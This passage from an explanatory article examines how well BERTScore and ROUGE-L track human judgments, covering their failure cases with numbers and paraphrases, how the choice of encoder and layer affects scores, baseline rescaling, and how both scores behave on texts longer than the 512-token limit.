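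A second test used captions that twelve systems wrote for photographs in COCO, a standard image collection. Each photograph had about five human captions as references, and a system caption's score was its highest against any of them. The human measure was the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human caption. BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.89 with this measure, its F score 0.32 and its precision −0.11, while ROUGE-L had 0.09. Several older metrics that compare characters or words did better than F. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the judges mainly wanted captions to mention the main objects in a picture, which recall rewards. They still recommend F for general use because it was the most reliable in translation.

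With twelve systems, the 95% confidence interval for the recall figure is roughly 0.64 to 0.97. That range includes the 0.80 that CharacTER, a metric based on character edits, reached on the same captions.

The researchers also tested how well the scores detect paraphrases. The easier dataset consisted of questions from the website Quora, some of which were duplicates. The harder one, PAWS, contains pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured the probability that a true paraphrase gets a higher score than a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

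| | Ordinary question pairs | Word-swapped pairs (PAWS) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| CharacTER | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| BERTScore F | 0.761 | 0.685 |

ROUGE-L was close to guessing on the swapped pairs. BERTScore did better, so its vectors carry some information about word order. It still gave the false paraphrase the higher score about three times in ten, and its lead over a metric that only counts character edits was small. A classifier trained on such examples reached 0.831.

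An appendix covers a fourth task, in which systems shortened sentences and short paragraphs. BERTScore recall had a correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings of how well the meaning survived, compared with 0.58 for BERTScore F and 0.51 for ROUGE-L. These short paragraphs were the longest texts in the validation, which otherwise covered translated sentences, captions and question pairs. No experiment scored a document.

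BERTScore is still tested mainly on translation, where it still does respectably. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, using texts chosen to be longer and harder than in earlier years. Raters built on large language models were best at ranking whole systems, but for individual segments the top three groups consisted of BERTScore, the similar vector-based metric YiSi-1, and chrF, which counts short sequences of characters. These outranked metrics trained on human ratings, which Lavie and colleagues describe as surprising and in need of further analysis. Since chrF did as well without any vectors, the result is not strong evidence that comparing meaning helped.

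In translation, as in summaries and long answers, the reference is not always the best text. *REBEAL* (2026) compiled data from the 2024 contest, in which annotators had marked the errors in every translation. The two human references for English to German ranked 6th and 9th of 19, and the one for English to Spanish ranked 8th of 15.

### Errors that BERTScore misses

Zhang and colleagues published examples in which BERTScore went wrong. They ranked 560 German-to-English sentence translations from most to least similar to their references, separately by human score, BERTScore and BLEU.

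| Reference | Candidate | Human rank | BERTScore rank | BLEU rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lack of knowledge of the German language | lack of knowledge of English | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| On Monday night | in the night of Tuesday | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| still running in the driveway | still in the driveway | 299 | 49 | 71 |
| about 5ft 11in tall | about 1,80 metres in size | 124 | 551 | 528 |
| multiple variables at play | several variables play a role | 30 | 446 | 552 |

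People rated the translation in the first row third from last because it names the wrong language, but BERTScore ranked it in the top quarter. Encoders learn by predicting missing words from their context, and "German" and "English" fit many of the same contexts, so their vectors are probably similar. Averaging over the tokens then shrinks the remaining difference. If the two words have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and the other 16 tokens match perfectly, the error lowers the average by only 0.012.

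In the last two rows, BERTScore makes the opposite error and scores good matches too low. Five feet eleven inches is 1.80 metres, but the tokens are very different, and BERTScore ranked the correct conversion near the bottom. It also undervalued the good paraphrase in the last row, although BLEU undervalued it even more.

BERTScore handles numbers particularly badly. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a BERTScore of 0.97 between "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20%. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored higher against an increase of 40% (0.976) than against one of 3.56% (0.964). The tokenizer splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56", and greedy matching then pairs "4" with "40".

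To see how general the problem is, Huang and colleagues changed numbers in thousands of sentences from company filings, news and social media. BERTScore rated the version with the number closest to the original above the version with the most distant one in 92% of cases when the changes were random, and in 83% when they followed rules such as adding a decimal or a zero. The score usually moves in the right direction, but by very little. In a harder test that compared changes in two different sentences, accuracy on the rule-based changes was 48%, no better than guessing. That test is less convincing because it measures changes by absolute size, so it counts a shift from 1,000 to 1,100 as larger than one from 1 to 50, which a careful reader might dispute.

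*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) searched for damaging edits that leave BERTScore almost unchanged. Changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised one score by 0.28%, and changing "This is waiting" to "These is waiting" raised another by 0.52%. These examples were hand-picked, and when the researchers turned such edits into general rules, the rules worked on only some of the texts. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), a study of translation errors that distort sentiment, found that BERTScore gave clearly low scores to nonsense but did not adequately penalize a translation in which one word had become its opposite.

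Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested whether BERTScore gives a correct translation a higher score than faulty ones. For each German sentence, they compared a correct translation and one or two faulty ones against a reference translation. BERTScore scored the correct translation highest in 75.5% of cases. BLEU did so in 36.2%, about the rate expected from guessing. BERTScore succeeded in every case where a translator had misread an ambiguous word, but in only 43% of those with errors involving function words, which are grammatical words such as "of" and "or". In one example, the reference was "You're crazy, aren't you?" and the faulty candidates included "You're crazy, or?". Some error categories are very small because Hanna and Bojar kept any with at least five examples.

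A harder version of the task used a corrected machine translation as the reference. The two candidates were the uncorrected machine translation and an independent human translation. The faulty machine translation shared most of its wording with the reference, unlike the correct human translation. BERTScore chose the correct translation 50% of the time or less for every type of error except untranslated words. When the independent human translation was the reference instead, accuracy was at least 97%.

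Style therefore had a larger effect on the score than correctness. In that collection, two correct translations of the same sentence averaged a rescaled score of 0.587 against each other. In a collection of corrected student essays, sentences that still contained five errors averaged 0.812 against a reference, because the sentence and its reference were edits of the same original. Removing all five errors raised the average only to 0.821. Hanna and Bojar concluded that BERTScore may be better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing closely related ones, or several outputs from the same system.

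## How much does the choice of encoder change BERTScore?

The choice of encoder has a large effect on BERTScore's values and a smaller one on their agreement with human judges. For example, the baseline is about 0.83 for English with RoBERTa-large, the BERTScore package's default English encoder, and about 0.62 for German with multilingual BERT, its default for most other languages. When Zhang and colleagues scored the same English translations with nine encoders, the average correlation with human marks ranged from 0.66 to 0.76. Even the lowest of these was higher than the 0.48 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences.

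### How an encoder splits words

An encoder's tokenizer keeps a word whole only if the word is in the encoder's vocabulary, a fixed list of words and word pieces. A multilingual encoder shares one list among all its languages, so it has room for fewer whole words from each.

*A new approach to calculating BERTScore for automatic assessment of translation quality* (Vetrov and Gorn, 2022) uses a ten-word Russian sentence to show how the choice of encoder affects BERTScore. It compares multilingual BERT, which covers 104 languages, with RuBERT, an encoder for Russian.

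| Russian word | Meaning | Tokens in multilingual BERT | Tokens in RuBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| большой | large | 1 | 1 |
| кусок | piece | 3 | 1 |
| бумаги | paper | 3 | 1 |
| сложенный | folded | 3 | 2 |
| Whole sentence, with punctuation | | 31 | 17 |

BERTScore averages over tokens, so a word counts more when the tokenizer splits it into more pieces. "Large" and "paper" have equal weight with RuBERT, but with multilingual BERT "paper" counts three times as much as "large", for no reason connected with meaning. Greedy matching may also pair a piece with part of an unrelated word. The pieces of кусок, for example, are к, ус and ок, and ус is also the Russian word for "moustache". The encoder combines each piece's vector with those of its neighbours, which can partly make up for the split. Splitting words into more pieces also makes a text reach the encoder's input limit sooner.

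Small differences in tokenizing can also change the score. RoBERTa's tokenizer turns repeated spaces into extra tokens, so Zhang and colleagues recommend in their documentation removing the extra spaces before scoring. They also warn that the fast version of a tokenizer can give different scores from the standard one.

### Why unrelated sentences score so high

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the high scores of unrelated sentences come from the geometry of the vectors, meaning the directions in which they tend to point. A simplified model shows how this could work. Suppose that every token vector v has length 1 and combines a direction c, which all tokens share, with a direction u, which depends on the token. Both c and u have length 1, they are at right angles, and s is the weight of the shared part:

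v = √s × c + √(1 − s) × u

The cosine of two such vectors is then

cos(v₁, v₂) = s + (1 − s) × cos(u₁, u₂)

If two tokens' own directions have a cosine of 0.5, BERTScore uses a cosine of 0.9 when s is 0.8 and 0.7 when s is 0.4. The two encoders carry the same information about these tokens, but their scores differ by 0.2. In this model, subtracting s and dividing by 1 − s gives back exactly 0.5. Baseline rescaling does the same calculation with the average score of unrelated sentences in place of s.

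In real encoders, the shared part differs from token to token. BERTScore also matches each token to the most similar one in the other sentence, even when the sentences are unrelated, which raises the baseline further. Rescaling is therefore only an approximate correction.

The baseline also depends slightly on the language. Translation scores in the original paper imply that multilingual BERT has a baseline of about 0.615 for German and 0.625 for French.

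Rescaling widens the BERTScore gap between two systems by an amount that depends on the baseline. A raw gap of 0.01 becomes 0.059 with RoBERTa-large, but 0.026 with multilingual BERT on German.

### Why a higher average does not mean a better metric

Suppose judges mark three texts, and BERTScore scores the same texts with two hypothetical encoders, P and Q. The baseline is 0.83 for P and 0.40 for Q.

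| Text | Judges' mark (of 10) | P, raw | P, rescaled | Q, raw | Q, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| B | 6 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| C | 3 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Average | 6 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.35 |

Encoder P gives higher scores than encoder Q in every row, before and after rescaling, but it ranks the texts in exactly the wrong order, while Q ranks them correctly. The average shows how high an encoder's scores tend to be, but checking whether it ranks texts correctly requires a comparison with judges.

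Rescaling does not make the two columns comparable either. After rescaling, unrelated sentences average 0 and identical texts score 1 with every encoder, but the score of a paraphrase or a sentence with one wrong number still depends on the encoder.

An encoder whose scores fall in a narrow range can still agree well with human judges, because correlation depends on the order and spacing of the scores, not on how much of the scale they occupy. RoBERTa's numerical range is "exceedingly small", and good and bad examples get very similar scores, according to the package's release notes as reproduced by PyUp, a site that tracks Python packages. Yet RoBERTa-large agreed with human marks better than most other encoders in the original tests.

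The text of an appendix to the original BERTScore paper gives uncased BERT-base as the encoder for a set of German-to-English scores, but the code in its footnote specifies RoBERTa-large, layer 17. The code is almost certainly right, because the raw and rescaled scores in the appendix's table imply a baseline of 0.831, as do the example scores for RoBERTa-large in the package's documentation. Without the code and both sets of scores, a reader could not tell which encoder was used.

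### Layers, and which encoder works best for English

Zhang and colleagues chose a layer for each encoder by computing BERTScore from every layer and correlating it with human ratings from the 2016 translation contest. For Chinese BERT they used English-to-Chinese data from 2017, because the 2016 data didn't include that language pair. Middle layers generally correlated best, and the correlation fell sharply in the last ones. The last layers probably specialize in the encoder's training task, predicting hidden words, and keep less general information about meaning.

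The table lists the chosen layers. The last column is the Pearson correlation between BERTScore's F and human marks for individual sentences in the 2017 contest, averaged over seven source languages. The layers of the nine English encoders were chosen without using those sentences.

| Encoder | Layers | Layer used | Average correlation, translations into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 9 | 0.71 |
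| BERT-base, extra training on paraphrases | 12 | 9 | 0.69 |
| BERT-large | 24 | 18 | 0.73 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 10 | 0.72 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 17 | 0.76 |
| RoBERTa-large, extra training on inference | 24 | 19 | 0.76 |
| XLNet-base | 12 | 5 | 0.66 |
| XLNet-large | 24 | 7 | 0.68 |
| XLM, English | 12 | 7 | 0.66 |
| Multilingual BERT | 12 | 9 | – |
| XLM, 100 languages | 16 | 11 | – |
| Chinese BERT | 12 | 8 | – |

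The best layer is about two thirds to five sixths of the way through BERT and RoBERTa encoders but less than halfway through XLNet, so a rule for choosing the layer in one family can fail in another.

Larger encoders did slightly better within each family. RoBERTa-large beat RoBERTa-base by 0.04, and BERT-large beat BERT-base by 0.02. (The larger XLNet also did better than the smaller one in these averages, although the paper reports the opposite.) The type of training mattered more. XLNet-large has as many layers as RoBERTa-large but scored 0.08 lower. XLNet learns by predicting words in shuffled order, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this gives a good starting point for further training but less useful vectors for comparing texts. The package still recommends XLNet for texts that are too long for BERT, which may reduce accuracy somewhat.

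Extra training could help or hurt. RoBERTa-large did slightly better on translations after training on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second. The paper also reports a significant improvement on the word-swapped sentence pairs, where ROUGE-L had done no better than guessing. Extra training on paraphrases lowered BERT-base's results on both tests. The paper's appendix recommends the MNLI-trained version of RoBERTa-large for English, although the plain version remained the package's default.

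The ranking of encoders also depends on the task. When scoring whole systems, most choices of encoder made no practical difference. On the 10,000 artificial systems from the 2018 contest, F correlated with human marks at 0.96 or higher for nearly every encoder and source language. The exception was Turkish, where RoBERTa-large reached 0.76 and BERT-base, a much smaller encoder, reached 0.92. The artificial Turkish systems all reuse sentences from the same five real systems, so this is weak evidence for BERT-base, but it is a good reason not to assume that the best encoder for scoring sentences is best for every task.

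The package now supports about 130 encoders. Its documentation ranks DeBERTa-xlarge, fine-tuned on natural language inference, as the best and suggests considering it instead of the default. The ranking comes from the 2016 contest data, which contain 3,360 sentence translations into English, 560 from each of six languages. The package uses the same data to choose each encoder's layer, which makes the published correlations slightly too favorable. More importantly, the ranking covers only single English sentences, so it may not hold for Korean news or reports of several pages.

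### Different tools, different defaults

Someone who runs "BERTScore" without naming an encoder gets whatever the tool supplies. The original package chooses by language:

| Language setting | Default encoder |
|---|---|
| English | RoBERTa-large |
| Scientific English | SciBERT |
| Chinese | Chinese BERT |
| Turkish | Turkish BERT |
| All others | Multilingual BERT |

German, French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean come under "all others". Version 0.3.10 added Turkish BERT to the list, and an older copy of the list on PyPI has no Turkish entry, so the encoder that the same command uses for Turkish text depends on the installed version.

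The gec-metrics toolkit for evaluating grammar correction defaults to uncased BERT-base with rescaling on (*Source code for gec_metrics.metrics.bertscore*), while the original package uses RoBERTa-large with rescaling off. The two programs therefore score the same English text with different encoders, layers and scales, but both results are called BERTScore. A newer package, modern-bert-score, uses the ModernBERT encoder.

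Scores also differ when people choose a smaller encoder for convenience. Hugging Face, which hosts a widely used version of BERTScore, notes in its documentation that RoBERTa-large takes up more than 1.4 GB and suggests a smaller encoder, such as the 268 MB DistilBERT, if that is a problem. This is sensible on a laptop, but the resulting scores are not comparable with those from RoBERTa-large.

### What happens with an encoder that the package does not list

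Each encoder in the package comes with a tuned layer, and some also have a baseline. Anyone who uses a different encoder has to supply both.

The package's documentation tells users to give the path to their encoder and the number of layers to use. If the user names an encoder but no layer, Hugging Face's version looks up the encoder in the package's fixed list and fails with an error if it is missing. In the forum thread *I want you to use different pretrain bert model embeddings*, a user scoring Bengali reported a "keyerror" after switching to DistilBERT. The thread does not establish the cause, but the current list includes DistilBERT, so the user's installation may have been outdated. The user had also chosen an English version of DistilBERT, which would have been a poor choice for Bengali even if the program had run.

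Given a layer number, a BERTScore program will score text in any language with any encoder and return a plausible value, without checking whether the encoder suits the text.

Choosing the layer well requires human ratings. The package includes a script that tests each layer of an English encoder against the 2016 translation ratings. For another language, the user needs rated texts in that language, as Zhang and colleagues had for Chinese. Without such data, the last layer is a bad choice, and a reasonable guess is a layer about three quarters of the way through a BERT-style encoder.

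A missing baseline is less serious, since rescaling does not affect the correlation with judges. The package can also read a user-supplied baseline file, and it includes example code for making one from random sentence pairs. The baseline must match the encoder, layer and language.

The larger risk is not noticing that the baseline is missing. According to its *BERT Score* documentation, Lightning AI's program downloads the baseline if the original package has one, and otherwise asks the user for a file. The modern-bert-score package stops with an error, according to its *Source code for modern_bert_score.bert_score*. The code of string2string, a Python library for comparing texts, prints a warning and continues without rescaling. If nobody reads the warning, a raw score of 0.90 can end up in a column of rescaled scores, where it would look like an excellent result.

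### One language or many

Zhang and colleagues recommend encoders for the specific language or domain "when possible", such as Chinese BERT. They consider multilingual BERT suitable for languages other than English but note that its performance is less stable for languages with little training text.

There are two main arguments for a language-specific encoder. Its vocabulary contains more whole words from the language, so BERTScore compares fewer word fragments. It has also usually been trained on more text in the language, including kinds that may be rare in a multilingual encoder's training data, so it should have better vectors for less common words and constructions.

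The arguments against using a single-language encoder are mostly practical. The package may have no tuned layer or baseline for it. Other researchers may have used multilingual BERT, so their scores can't be compared with the new ones. Some languages also have only a small encoder of their own. This is less of a drawback when the alternative is the package's default, multilingual BERT, which has only 12 layers itself. It matters more when the alternative is a larger multilingual encoder, if size helps in other languages as it did in English.

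Comparability with earlier work is also a weaker reason to use multilingual BERT than it seems, because scores from two studies that used it are comparable only if the references and settings were also the same. A researcher who needs to match earlier work can report scores from both encoders, since the second run takes only computer time.

The original BERTScore paper does not settle whether a language-specific encoder agrees better with judges than a multilingual one. Zhang and colleagues report using Chinese BERT for Chinese, and their main table gives a Kendall correlation of 0.364 with human scores for individual English-to-Chinese translations. But an appendix table gives the same figure for multilingual BERT, and the precision and recall figures match too. It is unclear which encoder produced these figures, and the paper has no second set to compare them with.

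The paper compares two multilingual encoders, multilingual BERT and the 100-language version of XLM. On the 2018 translations out of English, their average Kendall correlations over seven target languages were almost equal, at 0.515 and 0.518. XLM's correlation was 0.027 higher for Finnish and 0.029 lower for Czech, so the better encoder may depend on the language.

Vetrov and Gorn compared multilingual and single-language encoders in a small study of English-to-Russian translation. They translated about 100 random sentences from a thriller by an American writer with four machine translation programs. One linguist ranked the four translations of each sentence without knowing where they came from. Removing sentences with uncertain rankings left 70. In a second test, the linguist ranked two human translations and one by Google Translate for each of 58 sentences.

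The study had no reference translations, so it compared each Russian translation with the English original. This requires Russian and English vectors in the same space. Multilingual BERT provides this to some extent because one encoder processes both languages. An English BERT and RuBERT do not, because they were trained separately, so their vectors aren't directly comparable.

Vetrov and Gorn solved this with a rotation. They translated each Russian word by itself with Google Translate and looked for the result in the English sentence. They called each matching pair of words an anchor, then calculated the rotation that brought the anchors' Russian vectors as close as possible to their English ones. A rotation leaves the angles between the Russian word vectors unchanged, so it does not distort what RuBERT has learned about the words. For both kinds of encoder, they also rejoined split words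 by averaging the vectors of their pieces.

The table shows the average Spearman correlation between BERTScore's F and the linguist's rankings.

| Encoder | Words compared | Four machine translations, 70 sentences | Two human and one machine translation, 58 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | All | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| Multilingual BERT | Anchors only | −0.04 | −0.30 |
| English BERT and RuBERT | All | 0.33 | −0.35 |
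| English BERT and RuBERT | Anchors only | 0.57 | 0.10 |

If BERTScore had ranked the translations at random, the average over 70 sentences would have a standard error of about 0.07. The two results for multilingual BERT on machine translations are therefore indistinguishable from zero and do not show that it preferred worse translations. The 0.33 result for the two single-language encoders is well above chance.

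On the second test, random rankings would give a standard error of about 0.09, so −0.43 and −0.35 are both clearly negative. With all words included, the two single-language encoders did almost as badly as multilingual BERT. In one example, Google's translation had the highest BERTScore of the three, 0.762, but the linguist ranked it last. The linguist liked the human translators' paraphrasing, which moved their versions further from the English wording. BERTScore still favored literal translations when the encoder was changed.

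Vetrov and Gorn's study relied on one linguist and one novel, which limits what it shows about encoders. They also adjusted the single-language encoders with a rotation calculated from the same sentences they then scored, but did not adjust multilingual BERT this way, so some of the gain may come from the rotation. Rejoining the pieces of split words did not fix multilingual BERT's poor results, which suggests that word splitting was not its only problem. The study is good evidence against using multilingual BERT to compare a Russian translation with its English source. It is only indirect evidence about comparing two Russian texts, as ordinary BERTScore would, because the encoder then does not have to align Russian with English.

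*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) used BERTScore with an English BERT to compare French insurance clauses with simplified versions, then checked the scores against ratings by five law students. The correlation was 0.46, the highest of the seven existing metrics tested, but the test set had only about 90 pairs and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.28 to 0.61. An English encoder may do this well on French because a simplified clause repeats many words from the original, and identical words tend to get similar vectors even from an encoder trained mainly on another language. The paper did not test a French encoder in BERTScore, so it does not show how much a better-matched encoder would help.

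For Portuguese, Junqueira and Moreira (2026), in *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering*, collected human ratings of 200 answers that four language models wrote to 50 questions. The Spearman correlations between BERTScore's F and the ratings of correctness, completeness, relevance and clarity all lay between −0.06 and 0.03. The paper does not name the encoder, so these results are not evidence for or against multilingual BERT. The correlations may also be low because the ratings were close to the maximum. The four models' average correctness ratings were between 4.46 and 4.74 out of 5, which left little variation for any score to track.

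Better word splitting may not help either. Changing the tokenizer had mixed effects on ROUGE-L in a study by Mondshine and colleagues. The effect on BERTScore could differ, but these results are a reason to test each language separately.

### Encoders for specialist text

The same arguments apply to encoders for medicine, law and science. SciBERT, for example, was trained on scientific papers and has its own vocabulary, so it should split technical terms less often than a general encoder. The BERTScore package uses SciBERT when the user selects scientific English, and Zhang and colleagues mention a 2019 study that used it to evaluate summaries of scientific text.

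The original BERTScore paper recommends specialist encoders but didn't test any scientific, clinical or legal ones among its twelve. Selecting scientific English also replaces the 24-layer RoBERTa-large with the 12-layer SciBERT. In the translation results, moving from RoBERTa-large to RoBERTa-base lowered the correlation by 0.04. A smaller specialist encoder may therefore help only if its training on the subject more than makes up for its size.

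An encoder trained on specialist text may also fail to separate terms that specialists distinguish. Beauchemin and colleagues give an example from Quebec law, in which an automobile moves by mechanical force and a vehicle by mechanical or human force. A bicycle is therefore a vehicle but not an automobile. In legal documents, both words would appear in clauses about insurance, drivers and accidents, so an encoder trained on those documents could still give them similar vectors, just as a general encoder seems to do for "German" and "English".

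Training on human ratings addresses this problem more directly. Beauchemin and colleagues trained CamemBERT, a French encoder, to predict the law students' ratings. The resulting metric, JUDGEBERT, reached a correlation of 0.74 on clauses it had not seen in training, compared with 0.46 for BERTScore. But JUDGEBERT also uses a different method: instead of matching tokens, it reads both sentences together and outputs a rating. Because the encoder, the method and the training on the students' ratings all differ from BERTScore, we can't tell from this comparison how much the French encoder contributed.

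In the same study, Beauchemin and colleagues paired unrelated sentences from two Quebec laws and counted how often each metric gave a score of 1% or less. BERTScore never did, which they attribute to connections that encoders find between sentences with similar legal vocabulary. If these were raw scores, the baseline alone would explain the result. Rescaling would lower the average, but the standard baselines come from general web text. Two unrelated legal clauses share more vocabulary than two random web sentences, so they would probably still score above zero. A baseline from random pairs of legal sentences would give a more meaningful zero for legal text, and the package's example code can be used to calculate one.

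## What happens to the scores when texts run to thousands of words?

The tests of ROUGE-L and BERTScore described so far used sentences, captions and summaries of at most 400 words. Applying the same formulas to a report of several thousand words creates three problems. BERTScore usually covers only the opening of the text, because its encoder limits the length of its input. Even two unrelated texts get a ROUGE-L well above zero. Almost every token in a long text has a close match somewhere in the other text, so the BERTScores of good and bad candidates differ little.

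### Text beyond the 512-token limit

Most BERT-type encoders accept at most 512 tokens. Two of these mark the beginning and end of the text, which leaves 510, or roughly 400 English words. The usual BERTScore software ignores everything after that point.

| Length of the document in tokens | Share that BERTScore reads |
|---|---|
| 500 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 51% |
| 3,000 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5% |

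The software cuts the reference and the candidate separately, then compares the two openings. Candidates with the same first 510 tokens therefore get the same score, whether they continue with a sound analysis, continue with nonsense, or stop there. Section order also starts to matter, although BERTScore can normally match a token to one anywhere in the other text. If the reference states its conclusions first and the candidate states them last, the software cuts the candidate's conclusions before scoring.

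The limit is counted in tokens, so it affects some languages more than others. Judging by Vetrov and Gorn's example sentence, multilingual BERT would reach its limit after little more than half as much Russian text as RuBERT would.

Documents can exceed the 512-token limit without being very long. In *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023) found that 31% of the summaries in a collection of clinical notes exceeded it.

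### The ROUGE-L of unrelated texts

ROUGE-L has no input limit, but unrelated texts still score above zero because they share common words, and this baseline changes with length. Václav Chvátal and David Sankoff studied the longest common subsequence (LCS) of random sequences in 1975. If two texts of equal length consist of words drawn at random from the same list, their average LCS grows in proportion to their length. ROUGE-L for such texts is the LCS divided by that length, so it approaches a fixed value above zero as the texts get longer.

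If two pairs of random texts are joined end to end, so that each text is twice as long, the LCS of the first pair followed by the LCS of the second is a common subsequence of the joined texts, and there may be a longer one. Doubling the length therefore at least doubles the average LCS, so the average ROUGE-L of unrelated texts stays level or rises with each doubling. Since ROUGE-L cannot exceed 1, this average approaches a limit.

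The value the score settles at depends on the vocabulary. With k equally common words, it is close to 2/(1 + √k), which is 0.18 for 100 words and 0.06 for 1,000. English has far more than 1,000 words but uses a few of them very often. "The" alone makes up about 6% of ordinary text, and two words picked at random from English texts match roughly once in 130 times. A vocabulary of 130 equally common words would produce matches at the same rate, and the formula gives 0.16 for that vocabulary.

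This is only a rough estimate, because real sentences are not random lists of words. It is still more than half of the 0.25 to 0.29 that human summaries of the same document scored against one another in *References Matter*. (Those summaries were short, so unrelated texts of the same length would probably score somewhat below 0.16.)

Recall is even more misleading when the candidate is much longer than the reference. Extending the same approximation to texts of unequal length gives a recall of about 0.47 for a 5,000-word candidate scored against an unrelated 500-word reference. The candidate contains so many common words that nearly half of the reference's words appear in it in the same order. The F-score is about 0.09 because precision is low.

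One advantage of long texts is that unrelated ones should get very similar ROUGE-L scores. Changing a single word changes the LCS by at most one, so by a standard variance bound, the standard deviation of ROUGE-L between two random 3,000-word texts is below 0.02. Anyone who measures the typical score of unrelated texts among their own documents can tell whether a candidate is above it, though a higher score may still reflect only a shared subject or template.

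### Why BERTScores crowd together

BERTScore matches each token to the token in the other text with the highest cosine similarity, and that maximum tends to rise as the other text gets longer. If each token in an unrelated text independently has a 1% chance of a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given token, the chance that a text of n tokens contains at least one such match is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Tokens in the other text | Chance of at least one match of 0.8 or more |
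|---|---|
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

When two unrelated texts are 20 tokens long, most tokens have no close match in the other text, so the average score stays low. At 500 tokens, nearly every token has one, so the average rises. An identical text still scores 1, so the gap between the worst and best candidates narrows.

Baseline rescaling does not correct this. The standard baselines come from pairs of sentences, so they are too low for long texts, and unrelated documents would still average more than 0 after rescaling.

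Errors also lower the score less in a longer text. If a wrong word lowers one token's cosine by 0.2, BERTScore's average falls by 0.012 in a 17-token sentence but only 0.0004 in a 500-token text. Similarly, ROUGE-L loses only one match in 3,000 when a 3,000-word report leaves out "not".

The narrow range spoils a ranking only when the differences due to quality are smaller than those due to wording, style or length.

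### Ways to score the whole text

The most common way around the 512-token limit is to split the text into overlapping windows. Ben Abacha and colleagues cut long clinical notes into windows of up to 512 tokens with an overlap of 100, ran the encoder on each window and joined the resulting vectors into one list. A 3,000-token text needs eight windows. BERTScore then matches tokens across the complete texts as usual.

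The tokens in each window get their vectors without any information from the rest of the document. *Abstractive Text Summarization based on Language Model Conditioning and Locality Modeling* (2020) describes a summarization system that uses windows of 512 tokens, each starting 256 tokens after the last, and averages the vectors where windows overlap. Most tokens in that system have a context of 768 tokens, and those at the very beginning and end have 512. This is a small loss for a score based on matching words, which depends mostly on nearby context.

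A program that uses windows can also score each window separately and average the results, but this only works if both texts cover the same content in the same place. If the candidate has an extra 500-token introduction, every later window is compared with the wrong part of the reference. *HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, avoids this by matching tokens across the full texts. It runs ModernBERT in windows of 8,192 tokens that overlap by 1,024, and splits each overlap in the middle so that every token counts once. It takes the vectors from layer 22, the encoder's last layer. In older encoders the last layers did worse than the middle ones, so this choice needs its own test.

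Matching across the full texts avoids truncation but increases crowding, because each token's best match now comes from 3,000 candidates instead of 510.

Switching to an encoder that reads longer inputs changes the scale of BERTScore and can still leave text unscored. *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers* (2024) used DeBERTa-xlarge to score short explanations but BART-large to score complete peer reviews, because some reviews were longer than 512 tokens and BART reads up to 1,024. The paper's BERTScores for explanations are therefore not comparable with those for reviews. Even 1,024 tokens cover only about a third of a 3,000-token report.

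A third approach is to pair each sentence with its closest counterpart in the other text and average the pairs' scores. This keeps BERTScore close to the text lengths Zhang and colleagues tested, so their sentence baselines fit better. Summary-level ROUGE-L already works somewhat like this. Two texts of 100 sentences each have 10,000 possible pairs, which would take less than a minute to score at the speed Zhang and colleagues reported. But one sentence in the reference may correspond to three in the candidate, or to half of one. Choosing the best of 100 sentences also raises the scores of unrelated texts, though by less than choosing the best of 3,000 tokens.

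There is little evidence on how much any of these methods helps. Ben Abacha and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons. They gave medical terms extra weight in BERTScore, computed the score with and without windows, and correlated both versions with experts' counts of factual errors and omissions. The two correlations differed by at most 0.01 in every dataset. However, the average text length in these datasets ranged from 15 to 333 words, so most texts fitted into a single window and both versions did the same calculation. The comparison shows that windows do no harm on short texts, but provides almost no evidence about how they affect scores for long texts.

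*SLIDE* (2023) offers indirect evidence from machine translation. It moves a window of several sentences through a document and scores each window with COMET, a metric trained on human ratings. Filling each window with as many sentences as would fit into 500 tokens gave a score of 0.818 against human annotations of translation errors, considerably lower than using a fixed number of sentences. Giving an encoder as much text as it can hold is therefore not always best. The result may not carry over to BERTScore, which isn't trained on ratings, or to reports, whose sentences don't line up with those of a reference the way a translation's do with its source.

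### Deleting and rewording parts of a policy brief

Wu, Furnas and colleagues (2025), in *Sci2Pol*, tested both scores on policy briefs, which are short articles that explain a scientific paper to policymakers. They wanted to know whether automatic scores could grade briefs written by language models, and collected 85 papers with briefs by the same authors. For BERTScore, they compared a brief by Llama 3.1 8B about central banks and climate risk with the published one. They then deleted the generated brief's sections one at a time, first the policy implications, then the methods, the findings and the policy problem.

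| What is left of the brief | F | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.8644 | 0.8689 | 0.8599 |
| Without implications (75%) | 0.8666 | 0.8721 | 0.8612 |
| Without implications and methods (50%) | 0.8688 | 0.8829 | 0.8551 |
| Policy problem only (25%) | 0.8489 | 0.8828 | 0.8174 |
| Nothing but the title | 0.8264 | 0.8738 | 0.7839 |

The F-score was highest for the brief with half of its content missing. Deleting everything except the title lowered it by only 0.038.

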